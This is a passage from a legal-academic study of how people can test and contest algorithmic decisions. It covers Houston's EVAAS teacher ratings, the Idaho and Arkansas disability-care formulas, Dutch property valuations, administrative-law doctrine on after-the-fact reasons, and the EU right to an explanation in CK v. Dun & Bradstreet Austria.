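Houston's teachers could not change an input and run the program again, as an expert with access to TrueAllele can. Between 2011 and 2015 their school district rated many of them with a secret program called EVAAS, and they could lose their jobs over a low rating. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let their claim that this violated due process go to trial because they could not check their scores. Nobody offered the court a surrogate model, but the problem is closely comparable because the district argued that a general account of how EVAAS worked was enough. Two cases about care for disabled people, in Idaho and Arkansas, show what checking can reveal.

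### What EVAAS estimated

EVAAS, the Educational Value-Added Assessment System, is a product of the software company SAS. It is a value-added model, which tries to estimate from test results how much a teacher contributed to pupils' progress. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith outlined the method in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). EVAAS compares the average growth in the test scores of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The result then becomes an index:

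Teacher Gain Index = EVAAS score / standard error

The index is a teacher's score divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the score is. An index of 2 or more meant "well above", from −1 up to 1 meant "no detectable difference", and under −2 meant "well below". Suppose a teacher's pupils grew by 3 points less than the average. With a standard error of 1.6, the index is −1.88, but with 1.4 it is −2.14, which puts the teacher in the lowest category. Teachers could not calculate the score or the standard error themselves.

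Pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30 percent in 2014–15. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of its "ineffective" teachers, defined as those with an index of −2 or lower. It judged principals partly on whether the district met this goal. In practice, 20 to 25 percent of those teachers left each year. The district maintained that it never dismissed anyone on the scores alone, but it had written to four teachers giving poor student progress or low value-added growth as the reason for ending their employment.

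### The claims that failed and the one that survived

The teachers' union and nine teachers sued the district in 2014. The district asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a judge may grant if no factual dispute could change the outcome. Smith granted it on all but one claim.

The teachers argued that EVAAS was too poor a measure to be a rational way of identifying good teachers. They said its scores were volatile and disagreed with other measures. According to Education Week (2017), they also said teachers of high achievers and of pupils learning English risked lower scores. Smith held that even if this was true, the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' own experts, Jesse Rothstein, had conceded that there was good evidence that EVAAS scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

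Two other claims failed. The teachers argued that the system was unconstitutionally vague, but they knew that a low score could lead to dismissal. They also alleged that the district made supervisors adjust classroom ratings to match EVAAS scores, but Smith did not see how this amounted to unequal treatment under the Equal Protection Clause.

The surviving claim was about procedure. A teacher facing dismissal is entitled to know the reason in enough detail to show any error in it. For this claim, Smith set aside whether EVAAS measures good teaching and asked only whether a teacher could find out if SAS had calculated the score correctly, from the right data and with working software. The district had never audited the scores and conceded that any teacher who tried to reproduce one would fail. Rothstein could not reproduce them either, although he had far more access to the code than a teacher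 would get. He could criticise the rating system from outside, for example by noting that −1.99 and −2.01 are practically the same score but fall into different categories. But he testified that he would have needed SAS's equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions to recompute an individual score. His failure shows only that nobody outside SAS could tell whether a score was wrong.

### Why a description was not enough

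The district had given teachers an overview of value-added measurement, a general description of EVAAS and a guide to reading their reports. Each teacher also got a list of the pupils linked to them, with the share of each pupil's instruction attributed to that teacher. From this list a teacher might spot a pupil who had never been in the class, but not a mistake in anyone's test results or in the calculation.

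Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over positive drug tests. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They knew the laboratory's general methods and had been able to cross-examine its director, but the appeals court held that due process required a chance to run their own tests. A description of how a laboratory or a program is supposed to work can't show whether something went wrong with one person's sample or score.

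The district replied that the Constitution does not require teachers to be able to reproduce a score to the last decimal place, and that a hearing officer could treat the score as just one factor. Smith answered that a hundredth of a point could change a rating, and that no hearing officer could freely disregard the number the district used to identify ineffective teachers. The "one factor" argument had succeeded in *Loomis*, but the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence, and Wisconsin had no target for imprisoning people with high scores.

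The district had told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual score, because that meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could alter everyone else's reports. A simplified example shows how correcting one score can change others. Four teachers' pupils improve by 10, 8, 6 and 4 points, so the average is 7 and the teachers score +3, +1, −1 and −3. If the 10 should have been a 6, correcting it lowers the average to 6 and changes the scores to 0, +2, 0 and −2. The other three teachers each gain a point although their own data has not changed.

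One error among thousands of teachers would barely move the average, so Smith exaggerated the danger of a single error when he compared the system to a house of cards. But errors can affect teachers who share pupils more. If a school recorded last year's test results too high, this year's teacher would seem to have taught those pupils very little, and would have to check a colleague's data to find out why.

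The case settled in October 2017, before trial, so no court decided whether the scores were correct. Smith's opinion does not bind other judges, and no appeals court reviewed it. According to the American Federation of Teachers' statement *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

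### Idaho: a trade secret in a spreadsheet

*K.W. v. Armstrong* began in 2012, after Idaho cut the amounts it would spend on home support for adults with developmental disabilities. Some were cut by as much as 42 percent, according to the ACLU of Idaho (2019), the civil liberties group that represents these adults. Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for the support. An assessor interviews each person every year, and software converts the answers into a budget. In *AI in Government*, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Eppink (2023), told the US Senate that the state had refused to explain the cuts because its method was a "trade secret". When a judge ordered disclosure, it emerged that the method was a set of formulas in an Excel spreadsheet.

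Anyone could read these formulas. Judge Lynn Winmill's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), from the US District Court for the District of Idaho, describes how the software calculated one woman's budget. It started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and adjusted for her other answers in the same way. This is an exact feature attribution without a surrogate, but it does not explain a cut. Budgets had fallen after officials refitted the statistical model behind the formulas, so someone's budget could drop even if none of their answers had changed. Explaining a cut required a comparison with the previous year's budget rather than with the software's starting figure. Eppink reports that none of the officials he questioned could explain why the new model had cut some budgets so severely.

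Winmill repeatedly rejected the state's letters to participants. The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014) quotes his objection that one version of the letter did not explain "which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget".

Disclosure also let the plaintiffs' experts examine the data behind the formulas. The state had started with records of 3,512 people but could use only 733 of them, about 21 percent. One record gave a person's budget as $24 million. Officials estimated that the tool set too low a budget for 10 to 15 percent of participants. Staff had raised 62 percent of the budgets they reviewed individually, although people with inadequate budgets were probably the most likely to ask for a review. The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but Winmill replied that "averages do not negate specifics".

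In March 2016 he held that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, in violation of due process. He ordered the state to produce plans to:

- improve the tool and test it regularly;
- define the "health and safety" standard for raising a budget;
- make sure that every participant had a competent person to help with an appeal;
- let participants use the assessor's scoring booklet at their hearings.

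The state had let people look at the booklet but not copy it or present it as evidence, because a private publisher owned the copyright. A few points in it could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Winmill thought a protective order, limited mainly to the scoring pages, would deal with most of the publisher's concerns. In June 2016, the *Partial Declaratory Judgment* of the US District Court for the District of Idaho established a right to inspect and copy the state's own budget data and methods. The two sides had agreed to extend this right to the public.

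### Arkansas: an error found by redoing one case

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed, often up to 56 a week. In 2016 the state gave the decision to an algorithm that sorted people into tiers with fixed hours. According to Midpage's summary of the evidence, many people lost 40 to 56 percent of their hours, and some went without food or remained in soiled clothing.

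Ethel Jacobs challenged the cut to her care hours in federal court. During the trial, the algorithm's designer worked out which tier her answers put her in, and the state then admitted that it had used the wrong calculation. Its software vendor had installed a version that ignored diabetes. The Markup (2020) reports that the vendor had also failed to account properly for cerebral palsy, and that hundreds of people received too few hours as a result. The agency had not noticed either problem. Jacobs's lawyers also needed other people's records to assess the system. Under the *Agreed Protective Order* of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, they received care plans and assessment reports for use only in the case.

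The rulings were narrow despite this discovery. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs because the notice of her cut was inadequate, but it rejected her claim that the state had no clear standards. Seven other recipients sued in state court, where Judge Wendell Griffen barred the algorithm in May 2018 because the agency had not properly announced the change before adopting it. Legislators approved an emergency rule that same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The state switched to a different algorithm in January 2019. The Arkansas case is good evidence that recalculating a result can expose serious errors, but the courts did not hold that everyone has a right to recalculate one.

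### The right to test, and what it costs

Under the standard that the Houston and Idaho cases support, a public body that takes away a job or benefit because of a calculated score must give the person a way to test that score and to use the findings at a hearing. The person does not need to understand the formula, since an expert can do the testing.

Vendors and public bodies have reasons to resist disclosure. Houston's school district argued that due process did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. The publisher of Idaho's booklet feared losing sales and thought people might prepare their answers. Smith's solution was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact, which protects the vendor but leaves the public body without its tool.

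Idaho shows how disruptive this can be. For its new system, Idaho chose an assessment whose publisher refused to share the user's manual, although Eppink says the publisher sold it online for $130. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill ruled for the plaintiffs on the manual, and the publisher would no longer work with the state. He also held the state in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline, although he recognised its serious efforts. In January 2026 the state said it was "back to square one" in the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). Meanwhile, participants keep the highest budget they have had since July 2011.

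Testing is also expensive for the people affected. By the time of the settlement, Eppink's side had spent more than $40,000 on experts and over 2,000 hours on legal work. Under *Mathews*, a court can consider the government's costs, but much of Idaho's later expense arose because the state chose a product before securing the right to show people how it worked. A public body can make that right a condition of purchase.

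### A surrogate that the teacher cannot compare with EVAAS

Suppose Houston had given every teacher a surrogate, a short formula that usually came within 0.2 of the official index. A teacher with an official index of −2.10 enters her pupils' results and gets −1.95. She cannot tell whether the difference comes from a mistake by SAS or from the surrogate's imprecision. If the surrogate also gives −2.10, her score could still be wrong, because both models may have used the same incorrect test results. Like the laboratory's description of its methods in *Banks*, the surrogate does not let her test her own result.

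A surrogate model might still give a teacher's lawyer a lead. A good surrogate of the faulty Arkansas program would have given diabetes no weight, and someone who knew that diabetes should count would have noticed the error. Proving it would then have required the correct rules and a recalculation. In Idaho, a surrogate would have added nothing because the formulas were already readable and many of the problems were in the records used to create them.

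A local surrogate of EVAAS would also be very expensive. LIME might need 5,000 variations of one teacher's data, and if each required a new analysis of the whole district, Houston, which had refused to pay for one new analysis, would have had to pay for 5,000. SAS could have corrected the teacher's data and recalculated her actual score with a single run, though she would still have had to trust its software.

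## Reasons supplied after the decision: Dutch property valuations

When Dutch homeowners dispute the taxable value of their home, the model that calculated it is rarely rerun. In court, the municipality usually defends the value with a short table of similar houses that sold near the valuation date, which a valuer may have drawn up years after the decision. Valuers build the table from sale prices rather than the original model's outputs, so it is not a surrogate model. But it raises a legal problem closely comparable to that of surrogate explanations, because the authority defends a computed result with reasons that did not produce it. Dutch tax courts generally allow this. American and English courts that review public bodies are much stricter, mainly because their role is different.

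### How a municipality values a home

Under a law known as the WOZ, Dutch municipalities estimate the market value of every home each year and use it for property tax. Each estimate is for a date one year earlier. The value for 2026, for example, is the value on 1 January 2025, according to Gemeente Zaltbommel's *Verantwoordingsdocument Wet WOZ 2026*.

*Van black box naar glass box* (Kastelein, 2023) describes how staff feed a computer model with sales from at least a year before the valuation date to six months after it, along with features of the homes such as size, year of construction, maintenance and location. Valuers then compare the model's results with actual sale prices and may adjust the results.

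GBD, the municipal tax body that commissioned Kastelein's study, uses a regression on logarithms. In simplified form it is

ln(price) = b₀ + b₁ · ln(size of home) + b₂ · ln(size of plot) + other features

Because of the logarithms, each extra cubic metre adds less value than the one before. If b₁ were 0.6, a home twice as large would be worth 52 percent more, other things being equal. Most other municipalities use a "ground scale", a price per square metre of land that falls as the plot gets bigger. They subtract the value of the land and outbuildings from a sale price to get the value of the house itself.

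Owners can ask for a valuation report, which lists three comparable sales and explains that the value depends on more than those three. In 2022 owners objected to the values of 205,000 homes. Agents who charge only if they win handled about half of these objections.

### One value and three tables

A case about a semi-detached house in Hilversum, built in 1936, shows how the defence works. The municipality valued the house at €588,000 as of 1 January 2012. According to the appeals court (Gerechtshof Arnhem-Leeuwarden, 2024), the municipality kept this figure throughout but supported it with three sales in its report, four before the first court and five on appeal.

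For each house that had sold, the valuer did the following:

1. adjust the sale price to 1 January 2012;
2. subtract the value of the land and outbuildings;
3. divide the remainder by the volume of the house;
4. correct the result for differences in quality, maintenance, appearance, layout and facilities.

The five sales averaged €679 per cubic metre. The municipality applied a rate of €639 to the 637 cubic metres of the disputed house, then added €155,750 for the land, €20,000 for the garage and €5,000 for a dormer window.

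This does not reconstruct how the model arrived at €588,000. At the average rate, the house would have been worth about €613,000. The court quoted the rates for four of the sales, which ranged from €596 to €753 and would have put the house between about €560,000 and €660,000. The valuation therefore depends on which sales the valuer picks, just as a LIME explanation depends on the variations the explainer generates. But the municipality only had to show that its value was not too high, which did not require reproducing the calculation.

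The municipality still failed to prove its valuation. The house's kitchen and bathroom were more than 40 years old, and gas heaters warmed the rooms. The municipality had given these facilities the same "moderate" score as those of three houses in the table, although photographs showed that only the disputed house needed new ones. The owner had not proved her own figure of €445,000 either, so the court set the value at €540,000. Its judgment contains no analysis of the original model. The owner had also complained that the municipality withheld data, but the court did not rule on this because she had already won.

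In another case, the Gerechtshof Arnhem-Leeuwarden (2024) explained that a judge may choose a different basis for the value only after the municipality has failed to prove its figure and the owner has failed to prove a lower one.

### What an authority has to disclose

The Dutch law on disclosing automated calculations began in May 2017, when the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled on permits for six farms to emit nitrogen. The authorities had used AERIUS, a government program that calculates where nitrogen ends up, and a foundation challenged the permits. The Council held that the government had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program in full, in good time and on its own initiative, so that people could check and effectively contest decisions that relied on AERIUS.

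Kastelein points out that AERIUS was open source. Anyone with the skill could already read the code, but they would not necessarily learn from it why an official chose a particular emission figure or whether that figure was realistic.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands applied similar reasoning to property values in August 2018, in what Dutch lawyers call the black box ruling. The owner of a former clergy house had asked for the ground scale when he objected to the property's valuation, but the municipality supplied it only on appeal. Advocate General Koopman of the Parket bij de Hoge Raad (2023), which advises the Supreme Court, quotes the ruling's central passage in a later case. The court held that an authority does not have to hand over information that it cannot consult itself. But if a decision results wholly or partly from an automated process, and the person affected wants to check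 it, the authority must make the choices, data and assumptions transparent and verifiable, because otherwise the two sides would not be on an equal footing. This duty comes from Dutch administrative law and is separate from the EU right to an explanation.

The owner gained little, because both lower courts had found that the valuation was not too high. The municipality kept its valuation and only had to pay legal costs for withholding the scale.

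Lower courts have since disagreed about how much to disclose. Kastelein's overview of their rulings up to August 2022 includes these:

- A court in Rotterdam found a graph of sale prices inadequate because it did not identify the houses, while a court in The Hague accepted a similar graph the same month.
- Another court required a municipality to hand over a spreadsheet of about 20,000 properties behind its price index, even though nobody could calculate the index directly from it.
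- The appeals court in Amsterdam excused the municipality of Castricum because it said it had no access to the data.

The Castricum ruling is hard to reconcile with the duty to make automated decisions verifiable, as Kastelein also observes. If lack of access were a valid excuse, a municipality could escape the duty by buying a model from a company that doesn't share its data. The spreadsheet ruling has a different weakness. An owner who receives a large amount of data may understand the value no better than before, which Kastelein calls the black box paradox.

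### Whether a new method replaces the old one

An authority may generally support its valuation in a new way on appeal. In February 2022 a court in Oost-Brabant accepted a document about the municipality's valuation process together with a list of eighty sales. That ruling is a weak precedent because the owner did not dispute this method and the municipality had already lowered its figure. In August 2022 a court in Rotterdam rejected a demand for a ground scale because the municipality did not use one and had proved the value by another method. The new support must still be convincing. The appeals court in 's-Hertogenbosch was not satisfied when an official dropped the ground-scale calculation for a plot and relied on his own expertise instead.

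The law is less settled on whether the municipality must then still reveal the original model. Owners can request the data that underlie a value. The Gerechtshof Arnhem-Leeuwarden (2024) held that a municipality had not broken this rule by leaving out a comparison table at the objection stage, because a valuer had made the table only for the appeal and it did not underlie the value. The model's inputs do underlie the value, so by the same logic an owner who asks for them should get them, whatever the municipality plans to argue later. No ruling in Kastelein's overview holds that a new table ends that duty. However, in October 2022 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that a municipality need not show how it had calculated the taxable values of the comparison houses, because the dispute was only about the owner's home.

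The bigger problem is that a municipality can withhold its model's data, prove the value from sales, and often lose nothing but legal costs. Koopman proposes a stronger sanction for an authority that can only answer "computer says no", with the judge restoring the balance through the burden of proof or the weight given to the evidence.

Koopman's own case concerned a school that the authority valued at €10.2 million and the owner at €7.9 million. The authority had relied on a national guide, which assumed that the shell of such a building keeps 25 to 30 percent of its replacement value at the end of its expected life. Koopman found no evidence for that percentage in the published guide, yet the appeals court had required the owner to disprove it. Koopman advised the Supreme Court to overturn that judgment, and suggested that an owner who disputes the percentage in general should not have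 to prove it wrong, while an owner who accepts it but says that a particular school is an exception should have to prove the exception. The same division would be sensible for a surrogate. A person who disputes whether it describes the original model at all should not have to prove that it doesn't, especially without access to that model.

### Chenery and Ermakov

Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the main US authority against reasons supplied later, a court may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency used at the time. Managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was reviewing plans to reorganise the company. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares for shares in the new company on the same terms as other holders because, it said, court decisions on managers' duties ruled this out. The US Supreme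 Court found that they did not. The SEC's lawyers also defended the order on the basis of the agency's experience with reorganisations, but the Court refused to consider this because the SEC had not relied on it when it made the order.

The managers won a new decision, but the SEC reached the same result for reasons based on its experience. The Supreme Court upheld the new decision in 1947.

*R v. Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995) is the English counterpart. A man who had left Greece with his family applied to the council as homeless and said that harassment had driven them out. The council refused him by letter because it was not satisfied that the harassment had happened. When he went to court, the housing officer gave a different reason in a sworn statement, which was that the family could reasonably have stayed even if their account was true. The Court of Appeal would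 not let this replace the reason in the letter, and quashed the decision. An authority may use later evidence to clarify its reasons, and occasionally to correct or add to them, but not to change them fundamentally. The court worried that a looser rule would encourage careless decisions. It would also be unfair to people who went to court to contest one reason and then had to answer another.

### Reviewing a result and reviewing reasoning

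A Dutch tax judge has to decide whether a home was worth a given amount on a given date. Evidence that nobody considered at the time can help, and excluding it could leave a wrong value in place. The judge checks the individual value in full. It is not enough that the model is accurate on average, or that the regulator approved the municipality's work before the values went out. The Waarderingskamer's *Staat van de WOZ 2025* describes this approval. Until 2015 the law allowed errors of 2 to 5 percent, depending on the property's value, but it no longer does.

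The law gave the decision to the SEC in *Chenery* and to the council in *Ermakov*. The judges could check whether the decision was lawful but could not make it themselves. To uphold it for a new reason, they would have had to assume that the SEC or the council would have reached the same conclusion for that reason. The SEC later did, but the Court could not have known in 1943 that it would.

Suppose a valuation model recorded a house as 100 cubic metres too large and its kitchen as far worse than it was, and the two errors cancelled out. A judge reviewing the result would uphold the value, but one reviewing the reasoning would have good grounds to send the decision back, because the authority had relied on false facts.

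A surrogate model is awkward evidence whether the tribunal reviews the result or the reasoning. If the tribunal reviews the result, a close match with the original model proves little, since both may be wrong about the house's value. The Hilversum table was at least based on the prices buyers had paid. If the tribunal reviews the reasoning, the surrogate must reflect how the original model reached its result. The tree that used the bank branch instead of the postcode would fail that test, even though its outputs matched the original's perfectly.

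### Explaining a decision and justifying it

In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Deeks argues that US judges should ask for explanations when agencies use algorithms to make rules or decide cases. Agencies already have to give reasons, and Deeks thinks those reasons should include some account of the algorithm. Agencies that expected to be sued would then have a motive to obtain explainable systems in advance, and judges could work out case by case what sort of explanation suits each setting. Deeks accepts that explanations may cost money, reduce accuracy and expose trade secrets.

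The kind of explanation matters under *Chenery*. Deeks distinguishes methods that try to explain or replicate a model's reasoning from those that describe it from outside, such as by reporting its training data or its performance on new cases. An outside description can't show why the model rejected a particular applicant, but it could still be a genuine reason for the agency's decision to trust the model if officials had the test results before they used the model.

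Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, think judges who ask for explanations will often get the wrong thing. They call post-hoc methods "insincere-by-design" because these methods produce an account that fits the output, whether or not it describes how the output was reached. Like Rudin, they prefer readable models, but they expect this choice to reduce accuracy sometimes and would accept the loss openly.

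Their objection also exposes a gap in the legal doctrines. Under *Chenery* and *Ermakov*, courts distrust reasons that arrive late, partly because a person who has been challenged may invent a better one. Software can produce a SHAP explanation a second after the decision and print it in the same letter. That explanation would satisfy a rule about timing but might not give the decision's actual cause. But the charge of insincerity doesn't apply to every explanation computed after the decision, since a counterfactual explanation computed a year later from an archived copy of the original model is still true of that model.

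Two of the strongest critics of post-hoc explanations have since argued that explanation may be the wrong goal. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) separate motivating reasons, which led to a decision, from normative reasons, which make it a good one. An explanation has to give the motivating reasons, but a justification needs only normative ones. If an algorithm allocates donated organs, they argue, it should be judged on whether the resulting distribution is ethically acceptable. People can trust such a system without understanding it, as they trust paracetamol, provided that it is reliable and someone can justify what it does.

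This describes the Hilversum case well, since the municipality could have won with sales that its model never used, but it is less convincing as a general account of legal review. Babic and colleagues compare justification to the work of an appeals judge, who looks for errors and sound reasons, not the trial judge's true motives. Under *Chenery*, however, an appeals court still upholds a lower court's correct result even if the lower court gave a wrong reason, but agencies do not get the same latitude.

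Another of their examples also points to the limits of justification. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs that lowers a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, and argue that understanding it would reduce people's trust in it. That is true, but people would have good reason to distrust it, and could do so only because they knew what caused its decisions. If the algorithm were secret, a hospital could probably find a respectable medical reason for passing over any one driver, and the patient could not discover that the car had made the difference.

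## The European right to an explanation: CK v. Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria

In the EU, a person harmed by a fully automated decision can demand to know how the software reached it. The leading ruling on this right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A credit agency's software had rated a woman, known as CK, as too great a risk for a phone contract. The information the agency gave her described a very good credit rating, which can't have been why the phone company turned her down. The problem is closely comparable to that of surrogate explanations, since the judges had to say what a company owes someone when it has explained a result by a calculation other than the one behind the decision. The calculation the agency described was not strictly a surrogate, because nobody had fitted it to imitate the real one.

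### A phone contract for €10 a month

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions, for instance when a contract requires such a decision or the person consents, but the person can then still ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

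CK was refused a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The Austrian data protection authority then ordered the agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to explain its assessment of her. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand her score.

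The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, refused to do so. It considered that the agency had already met its duty, although the agency had told CK nothing more since she won. She challenged the refusal in Vienna's Administrative Court, which noticed the mismatch between the good rating in her file and the profiling that had led to the refusal. The court appointed an expert, who thought the agency had to disclose at least:

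- the personal data it had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert said the agency should also give CK a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

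That list matters because one person's score can fit many formulas. Suppose the score is a weighted average of three factors, the pass mark is 50, and CK has 90, 60 and 30. Equal weights give her 60, a pass. Weights of 10, 20 and 70 percent give her 42, a refusal, and so do weights of 0, 40 and 60 percent. If the agency tells her only about the 60, she can't see that anything is wrong. If she learns that her real score was 42, she can rule out equal weights but can't tell which of the other two formulas the agency used. She could work that out from the record of another applicant with 30, 90 and 60, who would score 63 under the first of those formulas and 72 under the second.

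### The procedure and principles actually applied

In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation". The GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation only in recital 71, which is part of its introduction and is not binding by itself. The judges found the right in Article 15 by looking at that article's purpose. They reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

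Under paragraph 58 of the judgment, the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" when it used the person's data to obtain a specific result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. Under paragraph 59, a company cannot meet this standard by handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the process in detail. The complexity of the process also does not excuse the company from explaining it. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been enough alone, though nothing in the judgment stops a court from ordering its disclosure along with an explanation.

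Under paragraph 62, a national court could find it sufficient, for profiling like CK's, to tell the person how far a change in the data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the agency had used the weights of 10, 20 and 70 percent, it could have told CK that she would have passed with 42 instead of 30 on the third factor, and that a score of 100 on the first would have raised her total only to 43. She would then know which factor to dispute without seeing the weights.

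The judges also said that CK was entitled to a copy of the profile the agency had produced for the phone company. If that profile's result really differed from the one based on "equal weighting", the agency had to explain the difference and how it had arrived at that profile.

### Whether a surrogate would be enough

A surrogate model seems to fail the test in paragraph 58, because it is not the model that the company applied. Its explanation may also defeat the purpose of the right, which is to help people contest decisions. In the earlier example, the lender's model refused people from the northern postcodes, but the surrogate gave the north branch as the reason. An applicant who received that explanation might move her account to another branch, apply again and be refused again because of her postcode.

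But companies have a serious argument for offering an approximation. If they must explain even a complex model, and disclosing the full model doesn't count as an explanation, they could argue that a good approximation is all they can give. The Court of Justice asked for a short explanation that a layperson can follow, and accepted that it need not include the full algorithm. For a neural network or hundreds of decision trees, an explanation that short has to leave out nearly everything. The judges wrote of "principles" as well as procedure, and said that the "logic involved" could cover a wide range of things. They didn't mention fidelity or exclude any method of explanation.

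The weakness in this reply is that a surrogate can add a reason the original model never used, whereas a summary that leaves things out can still be true of that model. The counterfactual in paragraph 62 is also intelligible, so a readable approximation is not the only option. It comes from the original model itself, though it doesn't give the whole procedure and a company could pick a counterfactual that suits it.

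The most defensible use of a surrogate under this ruling is therefore to choose which inputs to test. A bank could use one to identify the three or four inputs that probably mattered in an applicant's case, change each of them in the original model, and report only that model's results. If the bank sent out the surrogate's reasons without this step, it would risk breaching Article 15 for every applicant whose case the surrogate got wrong, even if its overall fidelity was high.

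As far as the published rulings show, no court has yet applied the judgment to LIME, SHAP or a fitted surrogate, so this argument still rests on the judgment's wording.

### Can the person check the explanation?

The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for the person to determine if the decision "was actually based on the information provided". Otherwise, it pointed out, any company could give false information and the right would be worthless.

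The Court of Justice answered only part of the question. It combined the question with two others and rephrased all three as how much a company has to explain. Where the Court discusses verification, it is referring to the accuracy of the personal data used in the decision, which people can check under a different part of Article 15. That would let CK correct a wrong date of birth, but not find out whether the agency had used the weights it described. Teachers in Houston had a similar list of their pupils and still couldn't tell whether their scores were right.

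The judgment improves CK's position. An explanation that doesn't match the procedure actually applied breaches the GDPR, even if it sounds plausible, and she can compare the explanation with her real profile, to which she has a right. But the judges neither adopted nor rejected the expert's list of other people's scores, and they did not give her a right to run the software, so she has few ways to discover that an explanation is false.

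A regulator can get more information, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets it demand everything it needs for its work, which could include the model. It could then enter CK's data, change one factor and check whether the result changed as the agency had said. That would test the explanation, but somebody would have to persuade the regulator to do it, and the authorities in Vienna and, later, in Hesse at first accepted the agencies' view that they had explained enough. Dutch administrative law goes further for public bodies, requiring them to make their automated decisions verifiable.

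### Trade secrets go to the judge

Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to their personal data where access would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case. A company that relies on secrecy, or on the privacy of other people in its data, must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much of it the person may learn. Secrecy may limit what the person is told, but it should not lead to a refusal to tell them anything.

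A US protective order usually lets the opponent's own expert see claimed trade secrets. After the *CK* ruling, the judge or regulator may be the only outsider who sees them, and neither has much reason to look for undocumented functions or odd results, as an opposing expert would. EU law has a closer equivalent to the US order in lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, where a court may restrict documents to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers. The Vienna court had raised that rule, but the Court of Justice based its answer on its earlier data protection rulings.

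The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the industry within two weeks of the judgment. It expected a high standard, warned that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough, and announced that agencies would have to give it the material behind any claim of secrecy. It also reminded the agencies that it could fine them.

Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the new procedure on 28 May 2025, in a case brought by a different man. According to PPC Land, the agency had denied making automated decisions, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent companies a rating of 2.02 and a "traffic light score" of 2 for him, which meant very good creditworthiness. According to an earlier order in the case, published by Jusline, the agency said the rating drew on data such as his payment history and debt collection proceedings. The court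 rejected the agency's claim of trade secrecy because, despite repeated requests, the agency never specified which information was secret or gave it to the court. The court gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

A regional court near Munich was less strict in LG München II (2025), where it said, five weeks after the *CK* ruling, that a credit agency could invoke trade secrecy for its algorithm. The court decided the case mainly on the ground that it involved no automated decision, so the remark about secrecy was not essential to the result. If the remark means that an agency only has to claim secrecy, it is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's ruling in *CK*.

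### Who can claim the right

The Munich court's main ground has caused claimants more trouble than trade secrecy. Article 15(1)(h) concerns automated decisions, and a credit agency can argue that it makes none because the bank or shop is what refuses the customer. The Court of Justice largely rejected this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party's choice to enter into, carry out or end a contract depends decisively on the score.

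National courts disagree about how a person can prove that a decision about them depended on a score. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, applied a strict standard on 11 June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a consumer's score in 2019. Such companies may automatically refuse to let a customer pay by invoice or in instalments if the score is too low, and the lower court had considered that possibility sufficient. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set aside the ruling because the lower court had not established that any particular decision had been made about this consumer, let alone one that depended on the score. It didn't discuss what a good explanation would contain.

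The court decided a second case on the same day, about the general economic statistics that an agency feeds into its scores. PPC Land reports that the court did not consider these statistics to be personal data, so a person can't demand them under the general right to see one's own data. The court expressly left open whether an agency must disclose them as part of the "logic involved". The ruling therefore rules out one way to obtain a model's parameters, but not the one that CK used.

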